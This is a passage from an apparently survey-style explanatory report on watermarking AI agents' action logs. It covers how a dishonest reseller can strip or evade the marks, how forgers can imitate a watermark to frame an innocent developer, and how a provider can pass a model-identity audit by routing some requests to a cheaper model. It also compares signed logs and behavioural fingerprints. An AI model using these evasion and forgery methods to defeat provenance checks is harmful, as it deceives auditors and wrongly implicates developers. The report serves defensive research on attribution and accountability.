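TRACE assumes a more determined editor, the dishonest reseller mentioned earlier. Besides passing off a provider's agent as its own, the reseller might advertise an expensive model while running a cheaper one. The reseller stores every log for billing, so it can edit those logs before a verifier sees them.

Gao and colleagues assume that the reseller does not have the secret keys and can change only the record of what the agent did, not the actions themselves. They also assume that it has to keep the logs useful and consistent with its bills.

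The reseller can disguise the agent's origin by deleting records or by rewriting them, paraphrasing observations and renaming actions. The two kinds of edit call for different step keys. As the earlier deletion examples showed, a key based on position fails after the first gap, while one based on the preceding action soon recovers. If the reseller instead renames "pay" to "charge card", every record keeps its position, so the position key still works, but the key based on the preceding action changes.

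A watermark generally survives an edit that changes neither the feature carrying the mark nor the information used to compute the key. Gao and colleagues conclude that no single key can survive both deletion and rewriting, so TRACE uses two watermarks with separate keys. The first, the selection channel, is the exponential race described earlier, with a step key based on the preceding actions. The second, the record-count channel (their "tally channel"), uses a key that depends only on position.

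TrajMark also combines two marks, but Zeng and colleagues designed its seals to break when someone edits the log, while both of TRACE's marks are meant to survive such edits.

### Marking the number of records

The record-count channel hides its signal in how many observation records follow each decision. The software treats a decision and the observations after it as one group and numbers the groups in order. For each group, it does the following:

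1. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from the second secret key, the task's identifier and the group's position.
2. If the number is below 0.5, the group should contain one observation record. Otherwise, it should contain two.
3. If the group needs a second record, the software adds one that repeats information already in the log. This involves no tool call and gives the agent nothing new.

The table shows an invented log in which the extra record is a copy of the result.

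| Position | Decision | Keyed number | Records required | Observations in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | 0.31 | 1 | "Three flights found" |
| 2 | Book | 0.78 | 2 | "Seat 14A held", copy |
| 3 | Pay | 0.64 | 2 | "Card declined", copy |
| 4 | Modify | 0.12 | 1 | "Payment card changed" |
| 5 | Pay | 0.55 | 2 | "Paid $280", copy |
| 6 | Check in | 0.09 | 1 | "Boarding pass issued" |

The verifier recomputes the required numbers and compares them with the log, and all six groups match. An unmarked agent that always logs one observation per decision would match half the time on average, so the probability of it matching six out of six is 1 in 64, and thirty out of thirty about one in a billion.

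If the reseller renames every action and paraphrases every result, the groups still contain 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1 records, so the test gives the same score. Gao and colleagues state as a theorem that an edit cannot change the record-count score unless it adds or removes records or changes which records are decisions.

If the reseller instead deletes all three copies, every group has one record and only positions 1, 4 and 6 match, as many as expected by chance. The extra records repeat earlier information by design, so a reseller could probably find them with a simple search for duplicates. Software that merges all the results of a call into one record would also erase the mark, even if nobody intended it to.

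On ALFWorld, the extra records make up about a third of all observation records. Gao and colleagues tested only random deletion, which also removes useful information. Deleting only the extra records would be more effective and would leave the customer's useful information intact. It would also disturb part of the selection channel, because TRACE's default settings include those records when computing the next step key.

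### The cost of removing both marks

By the first theorem, a reseller can lower the record-count score only by adding or removing records. For a reseller who wants to erase both watermarks, a second theorem adds a lower limit on the damage needed to erase the one in the selection channel.

Suppose a pool contains m decisions, each with an entropy of at least h nats, and the reseller corrupts the selection evidence for a of them. An untouched decision has an average score of at least 1 + h/2, and a corrupted one cannot score below zero. The expected z-score is therefore at least

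((m − a)(1 + h/2) − m) / √m.

To bring it down to a threshold θ, the reseller must corrupt at least

a ≥ m·h/(2 + h) − θ√m

decisions. With 400 decisions, an entropy of at least 1 nat each and a threshold of 2, this comes to 94 decisions. One edit can affect both the decision it changes and the key for the next one, so 47 edited records might be enough.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

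- Every decision stays in the log, has one main observation, and is in a place where the log format allows an extra record.
- The entropy limit applies to every decision. A single forced choice makes h zero, and the second bound then guarantees nothing.
- The reseller picks which decisions to corrupt without regard to their scores. By targeting actions that were surprising for the agent, it could remove more evidence per edit. Gao and colleagues leave open how many edits that would take.

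The theorem does not support their interpretation that a reseller can hide the agent's origin only by damaging the service it sells, because the theorem's definition of corruption includes renaming a tool. A reseller can rename every tool in every log with a search-and-replace, without affecting the customer's results. If it also removes the duplicate records, both marks are gone and the log is still a readable account of what happened.

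The remaining protection is an untested audit that would compare the reseller's log with the provider's own record of the agent's run. A match would already be strong evidence of where the log came from, so the watermark would add less. A verifier with access to the provider's record could also read the original actions from it, so rewriting the reseller's copy would not affect the selection channel.

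### Deleting and replacing records

TRACE tests rewriting with an attack called the LLM rewriter. A language model sees the observation, the available actions and the agent's choice, then picks a different action that would also have been plausible. The software puts this action in the log. The attack goes well beyond rewording, because the altered log gives a false account of what the agent did.

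The table shows how often the verifier detected each watermark on ToolBench at a false positive rate of 1%. The row for deletion alone is based on 15 runs and each of the other rows on nine. Every run pooled more than 100 trajectories.

| Observations deleted | Actions replaced | TRACE, selection | TRACE, record count | Red-green | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
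| 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 11% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 78% | 44% | 78% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 67% | 56% | 22% |
| 50% | 80% | 0% | 22% | 11% | 0% |
| 70% | 40% | 67% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| 70% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Only the record-count channel survived when the rewriter replaced most of the actions. The attack's design guarantees this result, so these rows confirm that the code matches the theorem.

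TRACE does less well when the reseller combines deletion with replacement. Judging by detection rates, both of its channels were already unreliable at 50% deletion with at least 60% replacement. Gao and colleagues describe the failures as mostly confined to 70% deletion with at least 60% replacement, but they base this on average z-scores. When the rewriter replaced 40% of actions, AgentMark did better than either channel, and its mark was detected in every run even at 70% deletion.

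Replacing actions can push the selection channel's score below what chance would produce. Any substitute action lost the keyed race, so its keyed number tends to be low. With two equally likely actions, the winner scores 1.5 on average and the loser 0.5, compared with 1 for an unmarked log. When every action was replaced, the channel's z-score was −3.5. Pooling more of these logs would make the score more negative. A strongly negative score could be a sign of tampering, but the verifier would need a separately calibrated test for it.

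### Grouping tools by meaning

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (October 2026) derives the key from a tool's general meaning rather than its exact name. A renamed tool should keep roughly the same meaning and so give the same key.

A small public encoder turns the name and description of each of 2,128 ToolBench tools into a vector. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into 100 clusters, placing each one with the nearest cluster centre. To place a renamed tool, the verifier encodes its new name and description and finds the nearest centre. For example, "get weather" and "fetch forecast" would probably belong to the same cluster.

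The watermark is a simplified version of SeqWM and uses the same test with wrong keys. The key and the preceding action's cluster determine which clusters are favoured at the next step, and the software usually makes the agent choose a tool from one of them.

In a test of the method, a separate model rewrote the name and description of every tool. About 88% of the tools stayed in their original clusters. Each check involves two actions, so roughly 78% of the checks should be unaffected.

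The next table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, with ranges across five open models. Each ToolBench group contains 20 trajectories, and each ALFWorld group contains three. The version with exact names uses the same watermark without clusters.

| Change to the log | ToolBench, exact names | ToolBench, clusters | ALFWorld, exact names | ALFWorld, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
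| None | 100% | 71–84% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Reworded | 5–17% | 49–66% | 0–1% | 92–97% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% | 90–94% | 65–79% |
| Reworded, 30% deleted | 3–8% | 21–34% | 0–1% | 48–56% |

Clusters made a large difference to detection in reworded logs. When the researchers randomly reassigned the rewritten descriptions to the wrong tools, detection for one model fell from 53% to 1%, which confirms that the method depends on meaning. But the ALFWorld figures depend on the settings. With other encoders and numbers of clusters, detection in reworded logs ranged from 36% to 96%. When the rewording was simulated differently, detection with exact names was about 40% instead of nearly zero.

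AgentAnchor's four categories of observation are clusters of the same kind. Rahaman and colleagues found that 56 of 58 moderately reworded observations stayed in the same category, and that 90.6% of the step keys were unchanged. With 16 clusters instead of four, only 83% of the reworded observations stayed in the same cluster.

### What the clusters cost

A cluster-based watermark cannot use a choice between two tools in the same cluster. In the ticket-booking example, suppose that booking, checking in and modifying a booking form one cluster. The five actions have 2.1 bits of entropy, but the three clusters that result from this grouping, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, have only 1.46 bits.

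The loss was larger on ToolBench, where an agent often chooses among similar tools. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* reports that clustering kept only 42–50% of the capacity per step. The researchers tried 63 combinations of settings, and none reached 60%. This loss probably explains why clusters did worse than exact names on unedited ToolBench logs.

The watermark also changes the agent's behaviour. The watermarked agent chose the unwatermarked agent's preferred action in 72–83% of ToolBench steps and 56–70% of ALFWorld steps. The paper does not report how this affected task success.

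Because the encoder is public, an editor can also look for names that move a tool into another cluster. When the researchers reworded only the 20% of actions closest to a cluster boundary, detection fell to 62%, compared with 76% when they reworded a random 20%. The software can leave these actions unmarked, but this reduces the capacity further.

### Translating the new names back

The paper's appendix contains evidence for a simpler solution. The verifier can use the encoder to match each renamed tool with the most similar original tool, then run the ordinary test on exact names. With the smallest Qwen model, the detection rate on reworded ToolBench logs was 99%, compared with 53% for clusters. When 30% of steps were also deleted, the rates were 90% and 34%.

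Translation works better because the watermark keeps its full capacity, and only the verifier has to deal with the rewording. Translation requires a list of the original tools, which the agent's owner would normally have. It also raised AgentMark's detection with a 16-bit identifier from 63% to 90%.

Both methods work only if the new names still describe the tools. A reseller who replaced every name with a code such as "tool 17" and removed the descriptions would leave the encoder with no information about what each tool does. The experiments did not include this kind of renaming.

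### Whether one key is enough

The table compares TRACE's record-count channel with the cluster-based watermark.

| | TRACE, record count | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Edits it can survive | Any change to the text, including false actions | Rewording that preserves a tool's meaning, and some missing steps |
| Edits that defeat it | Removing the extra records or whole steps | Replacing actions, or choosing names that fall in other clusters |
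| Added to the log | About one record for every two decisions | Nothing |
| Effect on the agent's choices | None | Changes many of them |

The October result is consistent with the strict form of Gao and colleagues' argument. They define rewriting as any change to the content of the records, and if an editor can replace every action with any other, no content remains on which to base a key. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* excludes edits that change what an action does, so it would probably fail against the LLM rewriter.

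But the argument is much weaker for rewording that preserves meaning. A tool's meaning survives both a new name and the deletion of other steps, so a key based on meaning can survive both. The cluster-based watermark did so only part of the time, while using exact names and translating reworded ones back succeeded in 90% of groups. TRACE's selection channel also uses action names, so translating them back should help it too, although nobody has tested this.

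TRACE is meant to catch a reseller whose customers need logs that describe what the agent did. That reseller has good reason to preserve a log's meaning when rewording it, so a single content-based key with translated names may be enough to detect the mark. The record-count channel is most useful against someone willing to falsify the agent's actions but not to remove a duplicate record.

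## Forged watermarks and false attribution

The attacks described so far try to remove a watermark. When they succeed, the verifier finds no watermark, and the agent's owner cannot show where a log came from. A forger instead produces a log that carries someone else's watermark. If the verifier accepts it, a developer takes the blame for something its agent never did.

Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a company whose shopping agent buys from an online marketplace. The company and the marketplace dispute a purchase, and a watermark in the log seems to show who made it. If the log is forged, the marketplace might block an honest company or accuse it of fraud. Once people know that forged logs can pass as real, the owner of a harmful agent can also dismiss a genuine log as a fake.

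Text watermarks can already be forged. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack, costing under $50, that approximated a watermark's rules by querying the model and then produced text that passed as watermarked more than 80% of the time. Two studies from October 2026 measured the same threat for agents.

### How repeated step keys reveal the watermark

If the software computes step keys from something that recurs, such as the agent's last few actions, the watermark favours the same actions each time that input recurs. Anyone who can read enough logs can identify those actions by counting how often they occur.

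Suppose a ticket-booking agent has just searched and booked, and its four possible next actions are equally likely without a watermark. The table shows the average number of times it would take each action in 100 visits to this situation. The red-green watermark has its usual bias of 2.0 and happens to favour paying and cancelling.

| Next action | No watermark | Red-green, same step key every time | Exponential race, same step key every time | Red-green, new step key every time |
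|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 25 | 44 | 0 | 25 |
| Check in | 25 | 6 | 100 | 25 |
| Modify | 25 | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Cancel | 25 | 44 | 0 | 25 |

If the step key repeats, someone who has never seen the secret key can easily tell which actions the watermark favours. This is true even of a distribution-preserving watermark, because the exponential race has the same winner whenever the key, the context and the probabilities recur. If the step key changes each time, the preferences cancel out.

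A forger can learn little from a few logs. An unmarked agent has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing only paying or cancelling in four visits, so four visits are too few to establish a pattern, though 100 are enough. The risk therefore grows with the number of logs a forger can read and how often the same context comes up. Rahaman and colleagues point out that several existing designs, including AgentMark, SeqWM, TRACE and TrajMark, use contexts that can recur across runs.

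### Forging a log from observed ones

Rahaman and colleagues measured the leak by replaying logged ALFWorld runs and embedding AgentAnchor's watermark in them with four kinds of step key. For each kind, a forger studied up to 200 marked logs and changed the actions in 50 unmarked ones to imitate the watermark. The table shows the results with 200 observed logs, at a threshold of 0.001. "Attributed" means the verifier also recovered the owner's identifier.

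| Step key based on | Genuine logs detected (of 50) | Forged logs detected (of 50) | Forged logs attributed to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number and last three actions, as in AgentMark | 48 | 17 | 8 |
| Last three actions, as in SeqWM | 47 | 9 | 4 |
| Categories of the last three observations | 45 | 41 | 21 |
| Session number and the same categories (AgentAnchor) | 44 | 1 | 0 |

The third design was almost as easy to forge as to detect. Its broad categories of observation help a verifier read a reworded log, but they also help a forger, because four categories give only 64 full contexts and each one recurs often. An exact sequence of three ALFWorld actions recurs much less often, which probably explains why the SeqWM-style key leaked less.

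In a related test, Rahaman and colleagues let the forger reuse session numbers it had already seen, which removes the protection that AgentAnchor's session number provides.

| Marked logs observed | Forgeries detected, new sessions (of 50) | Forgeries detected, reused sessions (of 50) | Forgeries attributed to the owner, reused sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 44 | 25 |

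Forgery succeeded much more often because the more effective of the two forging methods used a context only after seeing it at least twice. Pooling the forged logs made them more convincing. When the forger had observed 200 logs and sessions were reused, the verifier attributed all 30 pools of five forged logs to the innocent owner.

These rates are for a well-informed forger that had unmarked logs of the target tasks, including the agent's action probabilities, and studied marked logs of the same tasks. After studying 200 marked logs, the more effective method changed 84% of the actions but left the observations unchanged, so a careful reader might notice results that do not follow from the actions, though the watermark test does not check for this. Like the earlier deletion tests, the experiment compares only the step keys, so the forgery rates for Huang and colleagues' AgentMark and An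 and colleagues' SeqWM themselves could be higher or lower.

### What a session number protects

AgentAnchor's step keys include a public session number, which must be new for every run. The software computes the keys with HMAC, a standard keyed hash, so with a new number, preferences learned from earlier sessions give no information about those in the next, even if the observations are the same.

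Rahaman and colleagues prove that a forger who has seen only other sessions passes the test with probability at most the chosen threshold plus a negligible amount. The proof assumes that HMAC's outputs look random to anyone without the key, that the forger never sees the verifier's results, and that the verifier draws its wrong keys secretly. Across all their tests with new sessions, they made 672 decisions at a threshold of 0.001 and observed one false detection. The theory predicts an average of at most 0.67.

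This protection depends on the verifier having a trustworthy record of which session numbers are genuine, as well as the secret key and the information listed earlier for AgentAnchor. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the verifier, or the marketplace or gateway that starts each session, could issue and record the numbers. If the marketplace is a party to the dispute, the agent's owner also needs a copy of the record, because a dishonest marketplace could reissue an old number.

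A session number also makes the watermark easier to remove. When Rahaman and colleagues deleted the number from the logs, the verifier could not test any of them. Replacing the number with another valid one also reduced detection to zero.

The proof does not cover edited copies of genuine logs. Someone could change the one action on which an accusation rests and leave the rest of the watermark intact. Making a watermark harder to remove worsens this problem, because the watermark also survives more of these edits. After Rahaman and colleagues replaced 30% of the actions in marked ALFWorld logs, the verifier still detected the watermark in 28 of 50 single logs and attributed all ten pools of five logs to the owner. A match shows that the owner's agent produced some of the log, but it cannot show that the agent took the disputed action.

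Someone could also resubmit an old log as evidence of a new event. AgentAnchor does not detect this, so the verifier has to check whether the session number belongs to the event in dispute.

### Keyed binning

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* describes a weakness in its own design. The scheme groups tools by meaning with a public encoder, so a forger can work out which group any tool belongs to. A forger who learns from a marked log which groups the key favours can then choose tools from those groups, including tools that never appeared in the log. In the paper's test, observing one log was enough, and every forgery passed the watermark check.

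Keyed binning replaces the public groups with secret ones:

1. The encoder turns the tool's name and description into a vector, as before.
2. The secret key generates a set of random hyperplanes, flat boundaries that each divide the space of vectors in two.
3. The software records which side of each hyperplane the vector is on. With three hyperplanes, for example, a tool might get the code 101. Tools with the same code share a bucket.
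4. The software hashes the code with the secret key to get the bit that the watermark uses for that bucket.

The number of hyperplanes determines how often a new tool falls into a bucket the forger has already observed. The table shows the results on ToolBench with the paper's main encoder.

| Hyperplanes | New actions in an observed bucket | Forgeries accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
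| 8 | 97.7% | 19.2% | 2.9% |
| 16 | 58.6% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 32 | 2.8% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

With 64 hyperplanes, forged logs did no better than unmarked ones. In these experiments, which were separate from the detection tests, the software chose a favoured action 85% of the time rather than 95%. With other encoders or ALFWorld, forgery rates at 64 hyperplanes ranged from 1.6% to 9.2%, though the highest fell to 5.5% when the researchers repeated the test with more random seeds.

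The paper also proves that a forger cannot predict the bit for an unobserved bucket. The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that gives an independent random answer to every new input and reveals nothing except through queries. If the key has λ bits and the forger makes Q queries, its chance of guessing the bit is at most

1/2 + (Q + 1)/2^λ.

For a 128-bit key and a trillion queries, the second term is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Real hash functions are fixed programs, so the proof supports the design but does not guarantee that an implementation is secure. The proof also does not cover buckets the forger has already observed, so the number of hyperplanes matters.

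With 64 hyperplanes, the watermark probably can't recognise reworded tools. The paper reports that rewording moved a tool's vector by an average distance of 0.43. If the vectors have length 1, a random hyperplane separates two vectors that far apart about 14% of the time. The reworded tool would keep its 8-bit code about 30% of the time, but its 64-bit code only about once in 13,000 times. With 64 bits, almost every tool has its own bucket, much as if the watermark used exact names. Translating reworded names back before computing the buckets, as described in the previous section, might avoid the problem.

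Keyed binning does not help when a forger copies actions from marked logs, because the forger has nothing to predict. New sequences built from steps that followed one another in the observed logs passed 76–98% of the time across five models, close to the 88–98% for the owner's logs. Forgeries that mixed copied steps with other material passed less often. The rate was 44% when unbroken runs of copied steps made up three-quarters of the log, and 12% when they made up half. A forger who made three independent attempts, each with a 44% chance of passing, would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

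A session number should be a better defence against this kind of copying, because actions copied into a new session would match its step keys only by chance. AgentAnchor's proof covers any forging method that uses only other sessions.

### Why the wrong-key test is too easy

Earlier papers did not test a forger who had studied marked logs. Huang and colleagues describe one AgentMark experiment as a test of "key forgery", but it only decodes logs with a random wrong key. The low acceptance rates reported earlier show that an unrelated key is rarely accepted by chance.

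The verifier uses the owner's key, so a forger does not need to supply one. The forger only needs actions that fit the owner's key, and marked logs contain many examples. Huang and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the watermark to future work.

A low p-value from the wrong-key test does not rule out forgery. The calculation assumes that the log has no connection to the real key. A forger who imitates or copies marked logs creates such a connection, so the real key scores higher than the wrong ones. The test can show that a log is related to the key, but not whether the owner's agent or an imitator produced it.

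Gao and colleagues state that TRACE's dishonest reseller cannot forge the watermark because it lacks the keys. They assume that the keyed numbers look random to anyone without the key, which is reasonable for combinations of context and action that have never appeared. But the reseller stores every log, and an action in a marked log won its exponential race, so its number is probably high. Anyone who copies that action into a new log with the same context gets the same high score. Such opportunities are probably common because TRACE's context covers only the preceding step.

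TRACE's record-count channel should be harder to forge. Its key includes the task's identifier, so a forger can't learn from old logs how many records a new task requires. But TRACE accepts a log if either channel passes, so forging the selection channel is enough. Requiring both to pass would make forgery harder, but a reseller could then defeat the test by removing only one mark. Neither October study tested forgery against TRACE itself.

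### Who can check a result

Anyone who holds the secret key can produce a perfect forgery. In AgentAnchor, one key works for all 256 identifiers, so a dishonest verifier could frame any of the registered owners. Rahaman and colleagues therefore assume that everyone with the key is honest.

An agent's owner could also cheat by creating a marked log and claiming that it came from a rival it accuses of stealing the agent. A court would need to obtain the log from a source the owner does not control, and the owner should have deposited its key with a neutral party before the dispute. Otherwise, the owner could try 1,000 keys on an unmarked log and present the one with the lowest p-value, which would typically be about 0.001.

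An outside expert needs the key to repeat the test, but anyone who has the key can also forge the watermark. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise for text. Their watermark uses two keys and picks one at random for each token. The company publishes one key so that anyone can run a partial test, and keeps the other private. A forger who uses the public key raises the score for that key but not for the private one, and the company can check for this mismatch.

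Publishing everything, including the keys, would be risky. When Milis and colleagues released both keys of a similar watermark, a forger who changed 10% of the words got 48% of human-written texts accepted. When the detector returned only a yes or no, 0.1% were accepted. With the two-key design, the strongest forgery worked on almost all texts, but comparing the two scores exposed most of the forgeries.

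The same idea could work for agents, but the public test would need about four times as many decisions if only half carried the public mark. Cryptographic signatures that anyone can check do not yet solve the problem for text. Milis and colleagues report that existing versions either fail after modest edits or are impractical when the wording is predictable. An agent's decisions are often predictable too.

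### False alarms at scale

Innocent developers can also be blamed without any forgery. If a platform tests 100,000 unmarked logs at a false positive rate of 1%, it will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. The next table adds 100 marked logs and assumes that the verifier detects them all.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged logs that are really marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9% |
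| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 99% |

Testing one log against many keys also raises the risk of false attribution. If an investigator checks an unmarked log against the keys of 50 developers, with a false positive rate of 1% per key, the chance of wrongly naming at least one developer is about 39%.

Across all of Rahaman and colleagues' tests of edited single logs, AgentAnchor rarely made a false attribution, returning a wrong identifier in 8 of 2,970 decisions, or about one in 370.

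Forgers can also exploit repeated testing. AgentAnchor's guarantee applies to each log separately, so at a threshold of 0.001, someone who submits 1,000 forged logs can expect about one to pass. A public testing service would need to limit submissions, especially since the proof no longer applies once a forger can see the results.

A platform that screens many logs could treat the first match as a reason to investigate, then test new logs from the same account at a stricter threshold. This would eliminate most accidental matches, but only if the platform collected the new logs itself, since a forger who supplied the first log could supply more.

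## Signed logs and natural fingerprints as alternatives

A watermark match is statistical evidence that a log came from an agent using a particular secret key. A developer can also link an agent to its source by signing the agent's log, and an investigator can do so by comparing the agent's habits with those of known models. These habits form a natural fingerprint, which is present without anyone adding it.

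### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. To sign a record, software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. If someone changes the seat in a signed booking from window to aisle, the hash changes and the check fails.

In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), every tool call goes through a wrapper that produces a signed receipt. The receipt contains an identifier, the name of the tool, the time, and hashes of the arguments and the result. An auditor who later obtains the original arguments can hash them and check that the hashes match.

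Signatures avoid several weaknesses of watermarks. A single signed record can be verified on its own, whereas detecting a weak watermark can take hundreds of decisions. If someone changes the one action in dispute, its signature no longer verifies, even though a watermark can survive the change. Outsiders can also check signatures with the public key, which doesn't enable them to forge one.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The record could have been false when it was signed. *Verifiability-First Agents* argues that an agent cannot act undetected, but this is true only if the agent can reach its tools solely through the wrapper. Signing each record separately also doesn't reveal whether a record is missing. A common remedy is to include the previous record's hash in each new one, so that removing a record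 from the middle breaks the chain.

An investigator also has to know who owns the key. *AI Identity* (2026) describes signed agent cards, which are short files that list an agent's name, address and skills and link them to a publisher's key. A card records the publisher's claims about the agent, not the agent's later actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes agent identifiers for investigating incidents but warns that they could be stolen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that expire and that an agent cannot transfer, which would limit the damage from a theft.

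### When someone removes the signature

A signature is a separate piece of data attached to a record, so removing it leaves a readable record that looks as if nobody ever signed it. Gao and colleagues use this to argue for watermarks, since a dishonest reseller can drop the provider's signature. The reseller could also sign the log with its own key, and that signature would be valid because it proves only who issued the log, not whose agent produced it.

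A missing signature is informative if everyone expects one. A marketplace could refuse unsigned logs, for example, and a provider could keep signed copies to compare with a reseller's version. But a customer who believes the reseller built the agent has no reason to ask for another company's signature. A watermark can still help because it is part of the agent's choices, though the reseller can damage it too. Gao and colleagues present watermarks as a complement to authenticated logs.

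Some watermarks would conflict with signed receipts. AgentWM renames tools in the log after the agent has acted, so a receipt signed at the time of the call would not match the watermarked log. TRACE's duplicate records involve no tool call, so they would have no receipts and would be easier to find. Watermarks that only influence the agent's choice before it acts do not have this problem.

### Identifying the model behind a service

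*AI Identity* argues that behaviour cannot identify an agent, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. This is a good argument against relying on a single action, but how often an agent takes each action, measured over many actions, can still be distinctive.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, a separate team from AgentWM's, use these frequencies to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. The auditor needs access to a trusted copy of that model, such as the developer's official service. The test works as follows:

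1. The auditor prepares 20 tasks. Each one offers several tools that do the same job, such as calendar tools with different names, and a neutral request such as "schedule a meeting".
2. The auditor gives each task to the service and to the trusted copy 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools.
3. For each possible answer, the software divides its count by 1,000, the total number of queries to each side. It then adds up the squared differences between the two sides to get a distance.
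4. Within each task, the software pools the 100 answers, randomly splits them into two groups of 50 and recalculates the distance. It repeats this 1,000 times.
5. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the service fails the test.

For example, if the trusted copy chooses Gmail 30 times and Outlook 20 times, while the service chooses them 10 and 40 times, that task adds 0.02² + 0.02², or 0.0008, to the distance. The random splits show how large a distance to expect if both sides run the same model, so they serve as a baseline, like the wrong keys in a watermark test.

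The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never found a difference when comparing a model with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models. The 1,000 queries to a service typically cost less than a dollar. The test distinguished 37% of the open-model pairs when it used only five tasks with five repetitions each.

Two text-based tests, MET and RUT, also distinguished all 630 pairs. AgentProv's main advantage is that it is less sensitive to hidden instructions, which many services add to a user's request. Wang and colleagues measured this sensitivity by adding instructions to five models without changing the models, so every rejection in the next table is a false alarm. The LLMmap column shows a third text-based test, adapted to compare the meaning of answers.

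| Hidden instruction | MET | RUT | LLMmap, adapted | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

AgentProv clearly did better than MET and RUT, but its lead over LLMmap could be due to chance. One false alarm in 15 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 28%. The false alarm came from a small Gemma model that changed the format of its tool calls under the customer-service prompt. Many real agents have much longer instructions, some of which specify preferred tools.

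### How a provider can evade AgentProv

A dishonest provider can use the advertised model for some requests and a cheaper one for the rest, though this gives up part of its savings. If half the requests go to the genuine model, the differences in frequency halve and the squared distance falls to about a quarter. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini passed as GPT-4o once the genuine model handled 50% of requests, and GPT-5.4-mini passed as GPT-5.4 at 40%. An auditor could compensate by sending more queries, about four times as many in the 50% case.

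A cheaper model told to copy the advertised model's preferences still failed the test. Wang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on a larger one's answers to 48 tasks, and it passed on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. A provider that recognises the audit questions can replay the right answers, so the auditor needs new, private tasks.

An action watermark could also cause a false alarm. TRACE uses the same starting value for the first decision of every task, so a marked agent that gives the same probabilities each time would choose the same tool in all 50 repetitions. If the unmarked model chose that tool only 70% of the time, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the service runs a different model. The AgentProv experiments did not include agents with action watermarks.

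AgentProv tests a running service, not a log. If a log from last month is disputed, AgentProv cannot show which model produced it, because the service may have changed since then.

### Identifying a browser agent from its clicks

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified models without asking them any special questions. They gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, either answering questions on Wikipedia or shopping on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. They summarised each session as 41 numbers, such as the average time between clicks, and trained a classifier on half the tasks.

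The headline F1 score of 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. F1 combines how many of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. Averaged over all 14 models, the same classifier scored 73–79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The lowest individual score was 45%, for a small GLM model on a shopping task.

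These fingerprints depend heavily on the circumstances:

| Change to the test | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 73–79% |
| Train on one set of tasks, test on another from the same website | 41–56% |
| Train with one browser-control program (harness), test with another | Close to chance |
| Train on sessions from both harnesses | 74–81% |
| Stop after 10 recorded events | 27% |
| Stop after 100 recorded events | 72% |

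The classifier relied mostly on timing, so adding random delays between actions sharply reduced its accuracy. But a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost accuracy by using features such as where the agent clicked. Telling every agent to follow the same browsing procedure also worked only until the researchers retrained the classifier.

Unknown models are a bigger problem. When Lugoloobi and colleagues left a model out of the training data, the classifier was usually only somewhat better than chance at recognising that model's sessions as unfamiliar. With Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets. It would therefore often mistake Seed-2.0-Lite for a model it had been trained on.

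The method also needs more detail than an action log usually contains. A list of tool calls might show that an agent submitted a form, but not the position of each click or the pause before it.

### Two customers of one model

The harness results show that a fingerprint can reflect the software around a model as well as the model itself. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of this in *Whose Agent Are You?*, a study of six browser agents. Three of the agents ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, in different frameworks. A simple classifier that combined browsing behaviour with details of the network connection identified all six with 100% accuracy in its test.

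Neither the model nor the framework identifies the customer. If two companies rent the same agent and use the same settings, both copies have the same preferences, so AgentProv should find no difference between them, however many queries the auditor sends. If the companies' instructions differ, an investigator might be able to tell the copies apart, but only with sample sessions from each customer, and a change of instructions could invalidate the comparison.

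A watermark can distinguish the two companies because the provider can give each a different key or identifier. For example, if the watermark is distribution-preserving and each company has its own key, the first company's key reproduces every decision in that company's complete log but matches the other company's decisions only by chance.

A watermark match therefore points to whoever controlled the key, not to a particular model. If the first company switches to another model but keeps the watermarking software and key, its logs will still match, but their natural fingerprint will probably change.

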